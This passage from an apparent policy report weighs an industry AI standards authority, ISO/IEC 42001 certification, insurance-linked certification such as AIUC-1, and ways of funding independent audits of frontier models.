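Meta and many developers of open models would probably not be covered at first, and the rules for membership are undecided. Some people in the industry worry that the authority could become a barrier to competitors. Its founders could write rules that are lenient for themselves but expensive for smaller companies. Someone who had worked with the Forum doubted that founding another organisation would solve the problem.

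*Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader...* (Steele, 2026) argues from the history of finance that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight. The argument is strongest on enforcement, because the planned authority's powers over a company that breaks its rules are still unknown.

### Certificates and insurance

Makers of ordinary AI products already pay for certification. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems. A company that wants a certificate chooses a certification body and pays it for the audit, much as a sawmill does under FSC. ISO does not issue certificates. It earns money from selling copies of its standards and from the dues of national standards bodies, so it gains much less than FSC from each extra certificate.

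Like other auditors, this one has a reason to please the client that pays it. The certificate confirms only that a company has procedures for assessing and managing risks, which is less than buyers may assume. A developer could follow all its procedures and still release a dangerous model, just as chemical companies could follow their industry's early codes without polluting less.

Insurance could give the certifier a reason to be strict. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, has developed a standard for AI agents called AIUC-1 and links certification to insurance. Suppose an insurer charges $50,000 a year to cover a product for up to $5m, and bad testing raises the chance of a full claim by two percentage points. The added expected cost is $100,000, twice the premium, so the insurer should refuse to approve the product until the developer fixes the problem.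 A firm that only arranges the policy and keeps a $10,000 commission bears none of that cost and would still gain by approving the product.

This works best for common, moderate losses, such as an agent that gives customers wrong refunds. An insurer whose policy caps payouts at $5m pays the same for a $10m accident as for a $10bn one, so it would have little extra reason to worry about the catastrophic risks that the Forum was founded to address.

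### Who should pay for frontier audits

In 2025 the Forum called for "sustainable funding models" for assessment and warned that the field could not grow without them. It did not propose one or say whether its members should pay.

Permanent evaluation teams would be a small expense for the companies but a large one for donors. If an evaluator costs $500,000 a year, including computing and security, a team of six costs $3m, as much as the Forum's revenue in 2025. A team at each of the Forum's six members would cost $18m a year, so the AI Safety Fund's original $12m would have lasted eight months.

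The companies could pay into a common fund while someone else chose the assessors and decided what information they could access. Choosing assessors at random would be difficult for now because so few organisations can do the work. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, both use METR. The fund could start by guaranteeing several years of income to a few qualified teams, so that no company could end a team's work after one unfavourable report. A compulsory levy would prevent companies from leaving the fund, but it would need a law.

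The planned standards authority could collect the money, but its founders would then control their assessors' budgets as well as the assessors' accreditation. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests some models and could choose the assessors instead. According to 李, some of the authority's planners doubt that the centre has the resources even for the testing frontier models now need.
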